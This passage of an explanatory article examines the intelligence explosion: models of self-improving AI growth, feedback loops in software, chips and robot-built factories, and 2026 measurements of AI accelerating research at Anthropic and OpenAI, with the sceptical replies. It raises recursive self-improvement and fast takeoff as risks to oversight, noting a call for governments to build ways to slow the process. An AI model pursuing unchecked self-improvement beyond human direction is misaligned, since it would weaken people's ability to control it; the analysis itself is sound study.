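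Finally, the argument does not cover what goals the machines would have. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012) lists the "Explosion thesis" and the "Unfriendliness thesis" separately, and a person can accept either without the other. Yudkowsky, who has done much to spread alarm about AI, agreed that whether it is good or bad for an AI to have great power depends strictly on the AI's goals. He thought it possible in principle, though difficult in practice, to build an AI that keeps good goals while it improves itself. Good's proviso that the machine be docile requires something similar, which skill at designing machines does not guarantee.

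## When self-improvement accelerates: the mathematics

Good's argument leaves open whether self-improvement would speed up, hold steady or fade. To work that out, economists often start from a short equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the capability of an AI system, t is time, and dA/dt is how fast A is rising. The constant k sets the general pace, and the exponent r determines how much a more capable system speeds up further progress. When A doubles, progress becomes 2^r times as fast, which is about 1.4 times if r is 0.5, twice if r is 1, and four times if r is 2.

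If a system starts at A = 1 and k is 0.5 a year, A initially rises at half a unit a year whatever the value of r, but the growth rates for different values of r soon diverge.

| Time | A if r = 0.5 | A if r = 1 | A if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 18 months | 1.89 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 2 years | 2.25 | 2.72 | Unbounded |
| 10 years | 12.25 | 148 | – |

With r = 0.5, A keeps rising but its percentage growth slows, from 50% a year at the start to 33% a year after two years. With r = 1, the percentage stays constant, which is exponential growth. With r = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Going from 1 to 2 takes a year, from 2 to 4 six months, and from 4 to 8 three months. The infinitely many doubling times add up to two years, so the curve has a finite-time singularity, meaning that A passes every finite level before then.

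Under this equation, any exponent above 1 eventually leads to a singularity. The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised to find that an exponent of 2 was enough. His paper *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) then showed that an exponent closer to 1 only delays the singularity. In the example above, it comes after 20 years if r is 1.1 and after 200 years if r is 1.01.

This makes the threshold very hard to detect. After ten years, A would be about 132 if r were 0.99, 148 if r were 1, and 169 if r were 1.01. Only the last case leads to a singularity, but a forecaster with noisy measurements could hardly tell the three apart.

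### Where the exponent comes from

To explain the exponent, economists borrow a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In this version, A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work a system gets out of a given amount of computing. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.

The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for the progress lost when researchers duplicate work and have to coordinate. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is 0.75, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.7 times as fast. The exponent β (beta), which is greater than zero, measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the field advances. Thorstad compared this effect to fishing out a pond.

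With a fixed number of researchers, A cannot even grow exponentially, because its exponent is below 1. But AI that does research also adds to the labour. Suppose AI systems do all the research, on computing power C. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, so L = CA. Putting CA in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, this equation has the same form as the first, with k = δC^λ and an exponent of 1 + λ − β. The exponent is above 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, so growth is explosive if the extra AI researchers gained from each improvement speed up progress by more than the growing difficulty of ideas slows it down.

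For example, let λ be 0.75 and β be 0.5. Each time A doubles, the doubled workforce multiplies the percentage growth rate by 1.68 and harder problems divide it by 1.41, so the growth rate rises by 19%. If β were 1 instead, harder problems would halve the growth rate, and it would fall by 16% with every doubling even with AI doing all the research, so full automation alone is not enough for an explosion.

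The letter r has two meanings in this literature. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), Ord used it for the exponent of A, which is 1.25 when λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5. In an influential 2025 analysis, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used it for the returns to research, which is λ divided by β, or 1.5 in the same case. Ho and Whitfill explained these returns in terms of doublings in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). If doubling the number of researchers doubles software efficiency, the returns are 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, they are 2.

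The returns to research and the exponent cross 1 at the same point, so either one shows whether growth is explosive, but they can differ a lot on how explosive it is. With λ at 0.2 and β at 0.1, the returns are 2, while the exponent is only 1.1. Published estimates of the returns fall on both sides of 1, and Ho and Whitfill warned that the data behind them are flawed.

### Computers that speed up computing

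*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) described the same kind of feedback decades earlier. It assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that the pace of this improvement was proportional to the number of computer scientists, human or artificial. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the cost would halve every two years. If constant yearly spending were enough to buy a tenth of the human community's capacity at the starting price, the size of the community would reach infinity in about 11 years. With ten times the spending, this would take less than five years, and with a tenth of it, about 21.

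Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He noted that infinities in science usually mark the point where the equations break down. But he thought the scientific community could easily grow a hundredfold in those 11 years, and that this would be disruptive enough. The previous century had produced relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, fusion bombs and digital computers, and he asked readers to imagine all of them arriving in a single year.

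In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) asked how optimistic a model's assumptions must be to produce a singularity. His first model assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed, as when one discovery halves the work an algorithm needs and another doubles the number of circuits on a chip. Speed grows exponentially if people do the research at a steady pace, but the model produces a singularity if computers do it at a rate proportional to their speed.

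Moravec conceded that the first assumption was "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he weakened it. When he assumed that total computing power grew only as the square of knowledge, as it would if knowledge increased both the power of each computer and the number of computers, his equations still produced a singularity. When he assumed that computing power grew only in proportion to knowledge, they produced ordinary exponential growth.

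### Faster than exponential, without a singularity

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, growth is either exponential or slower, or it ends in a singularity. Ord showed that this result comes from using a power of A and need not hold for other functions. He replaced the right-hand side with any function f(A) and asked how long A would take to grow to infinity. Each small gain dA takes time dA/f(A), so the total time is the sum of these times. If f(A) stays positive and the sum is finite, there is a singularity.

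One function between the two cases is A multiplied by its own logarithm. The percentage growth rate is then the logarithm of A, which rises by the same amount with every doubling. Successive doublings take roughly 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... units of time. These times keep getting shorter, but their sum is infinite, so A never reaches infinity. It grows as a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent grows exponentially. Moravec had found a nearly identical case in 2003, and also found that squaring the logarithmic factor brings the singularity back.

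Such growth could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as the community grew, in proportion to the logarithm of its size. Ord later found that Kurzweil had suggested this in 2003, partly because he could not see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. But if improvement is continuous, the range of functions that behave this way is very narrow, and a modest increase in the difficulty of research would push growth out of it. Ord's more important result is that the range becomes much wider when improvement happens in separate rounds.

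### How long each round takes

In practice, a laboratory trains a model, the model helps design a successor, and the laboratory must train the successor before it can help design the next one. The equations above leave out this delay because in them every improvement, however small, speeds up research immediately.

With r = 2 and six-month rounds, A grows from 1 to 1.25, 1.64, 2.31 and then 3.65 after two years, if research runs throughout each round at the pace set at its start. The continuous version reaches infinity at the two-year mark. Growth in rounds is still very fast, with A at about 19 after three years, 3,200 after four and more than a trillion after five, but A is always finite. With monthly rounds, A would be about 11 after two years. No fixed round length, however short, can produce a singularity, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any period and each adds a finite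 amount.

Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, a term borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. If Tₙ is the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ is the gain in capability from it, then there is a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, since it allows infinitely many rounds in a finite time.
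2. The gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to more than any finite number. This is the boundlessness condition.

If the first condition fails, only finitely many rounds happen before any given date, so A is still finite on that date. If the second fails, A stays below some fixed level however many rounds there are. If both hold, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date, and A exceeds every finite level by then.

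Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. If the nth round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A, the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … years, is infinite, so there is no singularity. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, which is barely shorter, and adds only 1/n to A, the rounds take about a century in total and the gains add up to infinity, so there is a singularity. A singularity therefore depends mostly on making the rounds shorter, and the gain per round does not have to grow, provided it does not shrink too fast.

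A simplified version of Solomonoff's model, which Ord uses as an illustration, meets both conditions. AIs doing research double the speed of computers in two years. Running on the faster computers, they need one year for the next doubling, then half a year, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4, computers become infinitely fast after four years. They pass a thousand times their original speed less than two days before the four years are up.

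The last of those rounds are hard to believe, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. If no round in this example could take less than six months, computers would be 16 times as fast after four years, and their speed would then grow only exponentially, quadrupling every year.

Ord expects capability to grow in stages. It would first grow exponentially at a human pace, then faster than exponentially while automation shortens each round of improvement. Once the rounds can get no shorter, growth would be exponential again, but at a machine pace, and would finally level off.

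One objection is that some rounds are already extremely short, since an AI agent needs only seconds to rewrite the software that organises its work. Ord answers that such a loop improves only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, and would soon stop producing gains if the underlying model stayed the same. This is plausible, but it is a judgement about engineering that the theorem does not prove. The theorem also matters more for the strict definition of an intelligence explosion than for the loose one. The six-month example contains no singularity, but its trillionfold increase would still be drastic for the people living through it. As Ord points out, even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

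The theorem also affects what forecasters should measure. They often track doubling time, which depends on both how long a round takes and how much it gains. In the six-month example, A rises nearly thirtyfold in the second half of the fourth year, an average doubling time of about five weeks, and in the next six months the doubling time falls below three weeks, even though the rounds are no shorter. Similarly, a system whose monthly growth rate rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and so on would grow faster than exponentially but never reach a singularity.

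Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times. He also warns that, without strong assumptions about the shape of f(A), no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out a singularity, because slow growth can later become much faster.

### Several loops at once

Real AI research has more than one feedback loop, and Cunningham and colleagues worked out how to combine them using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. They multiply the elasticities along each chain of causes, then add the products for chains that lead to the same result.

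In the basic model, better algorithms affect the rate of further improvement directly, because existing ideas can make new ones easier or harder to find. They also make AI more capable, and more capable AI does more research. Suppose a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency directly raises the rate of improvement by 0.5%. Suppose it also raises AI capabilities by 2%, and each 1% of capability adds 0.3% to the rate of improvement, for another 0.6%. The total increase is 1.1%. Because this is larger than the 1% gain in efficiency, progress accelerates with no increase in human labour or computing power. If each 1% of capability added only 0.2%, the total would be 0.9% and growth would gradually slow.

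This condition for self-sustaining acceleration generalises the economists' equation. In that equation, the direct path contributes 1 − β and the path through AI labour contributes λ, so the total is the exponent of A. The newer model improves on it by letting the elasticities change over time. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration put the total below the threshold in September 2026, but rising.

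Changing elasticities can produce what the economists call a growth spurt. For example, training a model might involve two processes that each use half the computing power, with AI good at improving only one of them. If AI cuts the computing power that process needs by a factor of a hundred, the total falls by just under half, and further gains there hardly matter. Progress would accelerate for a while and then stall, unless AI also learned to improve the other process. A process can also reach a limit. Code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, for example, can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

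The acceleration might also be narrow. The loop needs only the abilities that help with AI research, such as optimising code, and these could improve much faster than the broader abilities that the rest of the economy needs. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, with breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry but slow progress in messier fields.

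Revenue creates another set of feedback loops. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. This can happen within a single company or across a whole economy. If each step responds strongly enough to the one before it, these loops can sustain an acceleration even when better algorithms alone could not, though they are slower because building chips takes time.

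### Software, chip designs and chip factories

Delays of this kind are central to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought. It distinguishes three feedback loops by what AI improves, and measures each loop's room for growth in "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for software efficiency.

| What AI improves | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone accelerates | Room for growth |
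|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering at AI laboratories | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Research at chip designers and equipment makers | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | About 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Building and running factories, including mining, with robots | Years to build a factory | About 80% | About 100,000-fold on Earth |

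Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate the loops in this order, which gives three types of intelligence explosion. A software explosion needs only the first loop. An "AI-technology" explosion needs the first two, which they give about a 75% chance of accelerating together. A "full-stack" explosion needs all three, which they give about a 90% chance. They call these estimates very rough and don't account for human obstacles such as regulation and war.

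The loop in which robots build more robots and factories is the slowest, but it is also the most likely to accelerate. Twice as many robots can build twice as much, as long as raw materials last, and any improvement in their design makes output more than double. Doubling software research may not double progress, because new ideas get harder to find. An explosion could therefore fail to happen in software but still happen years later in industry.

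Davidson and colleagues sketched three ways this could unfold:

- The software and chip-technology loops are too weak, so growth starts at roughly the pace of the early 2020s and becomes extremely fast only as robots expand industry.
- A rapid software explosion fades after about a thousandfold gain, and the slower loops take over later.
- Software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in the other two loops so much that progress never noticeably pauses.

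The type of explosion also affects who controls it. A software explosion could leave one country or even one company far ahead, most likely in the United States, where most of the chips and leading developers are. A full-stack explosion would need mines, power stations and factories, so it would spread control more widely and probably involve China and the Gulf states.

Bostrom described a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from human level to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days. Davidson and colleagues consider this very unlikely, given limited computing power and the months it takes to train a model. But they do not think today's delays are permanent, and they find it conceivable that effective compute will eventually double every day or so, about a hundred times the recent pace.

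Their evidence that physical production could keep up comes from fruit flies, which make small brains quickly. One pair can become about 200 adults in eight days. Flies also illustrate Ord's distinction between doubling time and generation time, because their number doubles in just over a day, while each generation takes about eight. But a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary software, and a factory that makes general-purpose chips may never be able to reproduce that fast.

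### Where the curves stop

The standard way to turn one of these curves into an S-curve is to multiply the growth rate by 1 − A/K, where K is the highest level A can reach. If K is 1,000, growth at A = 10 is 99% of what it would be with no ceiling, so the ceiling would be almost undetectable in early measurements. At A = 500, growth is half the unrestricted rate, and at A = 1,000 it stops.

Nobody knows where K is for AI. Ord lists several possible ceilings. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. The best possible silicon chip might fall well short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network well short of the best possible algorithm. Training data might lack knowledge that people rarely write down. The first self-improving system might also have some flaw that stalls it before any of these limits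 matters. An intelligence explosion therefore need not end in something close to omniscience, and different explosions could end at different levels.

The other gap concerns A, which measures software efficiency in the research model. Growth in A therefore means that the same chips can run more copies of an equally able researcher. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, and notes that an actual intelligence explosion has yet to be modelled. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But there is no agreed scale for intelligence. Some researchers equate it with the range of tasks a system can do, others with how efficiently it learns new ones.

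As with chess ratings, exponential growth on one scale can be a straight line on another. A singularity is harder to remove by changing the scale, because if A goes to infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm.

The scales no longer agree when one of them has a maximum. If a system makes one mistake in every hundred tasks, then one in a thousand, then none, the average number of tasks between mistakes goes from a hundred to a thousand to infinity, which is a singularity, while its accuracy only rises from 99% to 99.9% to 100%.

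The evaluator METR reports a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. Ord thinks this widely used measure of AI progress could become infinite while a model remained worse than a person at learning from a few examples or coming up with an original idea. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability only on the kinds of computer task that METR tests, at any length.

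## How much AI already contributes to building AI

In 2026 AI companies began publishing figures on how much of their research and development their own models do. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, described two ways to interpret such figures. Some observers see the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others see a more mundane change, like the switch from machine code to modern programming languages, which made programmers faster but left them in charge. A large share of work done by AI is consistent with either view, so it matters more whether research has sped up and whether something else, such as a shortage of chips, will hold it back.

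### How much of the work AI does

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, reports that Anthropic's model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1% five months earlier. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervised.

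*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its model development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories, some nested inside others. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task. A separate Claude evaluator then rated the AI's part on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. More than 90% of the work was rated as collaboration or higher, and none was rated as fully autonomous.

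Claude both did the work and graded it, which is a reason to treat 26% as approximate. The rise from 1% is harder to dismiss, unless its grading also became more lenient in those five months.

The figure is also a poor measure of speed. If all the tasks took equal amounts of staff time and Claude did its 26% instantly, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74% would take as long as before. Any larger speed-up has to come from the work that people and AI do together.

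Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that AI's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Staff were also merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate what this implies for research. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so eight times the code does not mean eight times the research. But in every standard economic model Kwa tried, a researcher's output more than doubled, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and the assumption is a strong one because AI can easily write more code than a problem needs.

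*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Human attention had become the bottleneck, so staff built tools to monitor the agents. Adding more agents helps only as far as people are willing to rely on work they have not read.

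OpenAI's figures look less even across tasks. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI published a follow-up report in November, subtitled "The jagged frontier". Agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. Some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day.

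These results are compatible, because an agent can sometimes finish a job of several days and still fail at more than half of the jobs that would take an afternoon. The failure rate on the shorter jobs matters more to a company deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised.

### Whether research has sped up

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small outside team, given access by Anthropic, spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

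Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. That score rose an estimated 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the rise, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

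METR's team was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not cause the acceleration. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that without AI's help progress would be running at about 1.2 times the old rate instead of 1.9. But the guess is much less certain than the measurement, and the team thought other causes had probably contributed to the first acceleration in late 2025. They also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers at the company spoke of "signs of life".

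Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the main point. Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, noted that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

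In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Public benchmarks also show a narrow acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. A computer can check answers in both fields, so companies can train models on them by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets a reward for each success. Epoch AI found no acceleration on another test, which recent training had not targeted, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison and could easily have missed one.

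### What time horizons measure

METR's time horizons are the most widely cited evidence of steady exponential progress. To calculate one, researchers pay skilled people to attempt a set of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and record how long the successful attempts take. They then give the same tasks to a model and fit a curve to find the task length, measured in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

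*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best public models had horizons of about an hour in March 2025 and of up to 27 hours, on a new set of harder tasks, by November 2026.

A 27-hour horizon does not mean a model can take over three days of an employee's work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people who set the times are closer to new hires or freelancers, who start with no knowledge of the project. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and models do worse on messier work.

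*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons may have required little improvement in the models.

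Models also do much worse when the work calls for judgment. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which is part of its staff's job. Its employees considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing an article in MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

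### Ideas have to be tested on chips

An AI researcher usually has to run an experiment to find out whether an idea works. To test a new order for a model's training data, for example, the researcher trains one small model with the old order and another with the new one, then compares them. If the new order works better, the laboratory repeats the test with larger models, because gains in small models often disappear in large ones. Each test occupies chips for days or weeks. If automation added a million researchers but no chips, most of them would have to wait for chips to run their tests.

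In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded that software progress could plausibly keep accelerating after full automation even if the stock of chips never grew. In their model's terms, the returns to software research are plausibly above 1. One of their reasons is that better algorithms have historically both improved models and reduced the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more and more tests.

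This works if experiments of the same size as before remain useful. If frontier models keep growing and only experiments near their size are informative, larger experiments will use up the savings and the queue will stay as long as before.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (July 2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how easily research labour can replace computing power in AI research, a measure called the elasticity of substitution. They used figures on research staff and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If the elasticity is above 1, enough extra research labour can make up for any shortage of chips, but if it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips eventually caps the rate of progress, however many researchers there are.

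The basic model gave an elasticity of about 2.6, which favours an explosion. A second model, which assumed that useful experiments grow along with frontier models, gave about zero, meaning that extra researchers without extra chips add almost nothing. Both models used data from the same companies and years. Choosing between them depends on whether useful experiments do have to grow with frontier models, an engineering question that the data could not resolve.

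Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in AI capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than outsiders had typically guessed. This counts against the idea that each advance needs a much larger training run. But Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Laboratories need chips both for the experiments that lead to better algorithms and for the final training run.

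A laboratory can make better use of its chips by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 recruited experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model or the expert designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran all the experiments. Measured against the best human attempt on each task, the model used compute 2.3 times as efficiently, and the efficiency of models had been doubling about every three months since December 2025. If the result carries over to experiments at the frontier, a laboratory with such a model could learn as much from its chips as a rival with more than twice as many. The study doesn't show whether the result carries over, because it used only eight tasks, all of which outside experts could attempt.

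Anthropic's internal tests gave similar results. At difficult moments in real research sessions, Claude's choice of the next step matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In another experiment, agents closed 97% of the performance gap on a research task, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, so they did better partly because they put in more labor, but automating research would supply that extra labor.

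### The case for an explosion

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in September 2026, argues for taking an explosion seriously. More than twenty researchers wrote it, including neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI today. The researchers argue that once a model reaches expert level, a single developer could run copies equal to millions of top researchers, and those copies would help build better successors. They think this could overcome diminishing returns and the tasks that resist automation, so that years of progress would take months or less.

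The AI pioneers who warn of an intelligence explosion do not treat it as certain. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, lists the obstacles they acknowledge, including limited computing power, diminishing returns and slow training runs. They mainly argue that governments should gain visibility into AI companies and build ways to slow the process before it starts, because afterwards "the window for action may close".

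METR's findings at Anthropic came five weeks later and strengthened the case. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights the evaluators' remark that they saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The size of the speed-up surprised people who follow the subject closely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. It also quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's automation figures, in which Claude leads internal research by mid-2027 and nearly fully automates it by the end of that year.

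The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, shortened its forecasts within days. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the contributors expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down by a lot. Previously, even the contributor with the shortest timeline had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The contributors put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence was METR's estimate of the speed-up at one laboratory, so the forecast is subject to the same uncertainty.

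### The case for fast but steady progress

Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Keeping up the pace of AI progress has taken exponentially more resources, and ideas get harder to find, so better AI may be needed just to keep progress from slowing. If so, a laboratory could automate more and more of its work while its rate of progress stayed the same.

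This is probably the best sceptical argument, because it explains how AI's share of research could rise sharply without an intelligence explosion. METR's assessment, published after Naam's essay, fits the argument less well. If AI were only offsetting the growing difficulty of research, the pace at Anthropic would have stayed about the same, but it seems to have nearly doubled. Naam's margin is also smaller than it sounds, because a loop that is five to ten times too weak needs only two or three doublings to reach the threshold, and nobody has measured how fast its strength is growing. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration also placed the loop's strength below the threshold, but rising.

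Naam replied in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) by comparing the benchmarks with data on the work that agents do inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, extrapolated METR horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own tasks, and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would delay the forecasts by only some months, because horizons double so quickly. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the disagreement is about how fast horizons are growing, and four months of data from one company aren't enough to settle it.

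Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan gave a different reason for doubt in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results a computer can check and open-ended ones, and they expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects. METR's failed evaluation designs illustrate this gap. Much of AI research does have checkable results, which partly answers their doubt, since a laboratory can measure whether a training method lowers a model's errors. An explosion could therefore happen inside laboratories but be slow to affect hospitals and courts.

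In a November 2026 debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. That is perhaps a third to a half of the probability the AI Futures Project would give for a similar event a year earlier. A 20% chance is still far too high to ignore, so both sides have reason to prepare.

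In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel accepted much of the sceptics' evidence, saying that models lack basic abilities to learn on the job and that this limits their usefulness, but still expected superintelligence by 2030. The economist Noah Smith doubts that the dispute matters as much as people think. He wrote in his introduction to Naam's essay that the AI of 2040 would look godlike with or without an explosion, and he develops this view in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). He may be right about the long run, but whether the change takes fourteen years or one matters a great deal to a parliament that needs three years to pass a law.

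### Whether the singularity has begun

In 2026, several technology executives said in various ways that the singularity had begun: Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Jack Clark, and Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was more cautious and spoke of its "foothills".

Whether they were right depends on the definition.

| Sense of the term | What it requires | Position in late 2026 |
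|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's singularity | Technological change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly | Arguable, because nobody has said how much change is enough |
| Vinge's singularity | Minds greater than human, after which people's models of the world fail | Not reached: AI surpasses people at some tasks, but people still direct AI research |
| Intelligence explosion, loose sense | Years of progress in months or less | Not reached: about two years of earlier progress in one year at Anthropic |
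| Intelligence explosion, strict sense | Capabilities that go to infinity in finite time | Not reached, and no measurement over a limited period could confirm that it is coming |

Altman had explained his meaning a year earlier in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", but also that the singularity happens "bit by bit", and he predicted what AI would be able to do in 2026 and 2027. Someone who had crossed Vinge's horizon could not make such forecasts with any confidence. Altman was describing a smooth, steep curve, which is closer to Kurzweil's idea. His claim is defensible in that sense but not, for now, in Vinge's, because by OpenAI's own account people set research priorities and decide whether to deploy a system.

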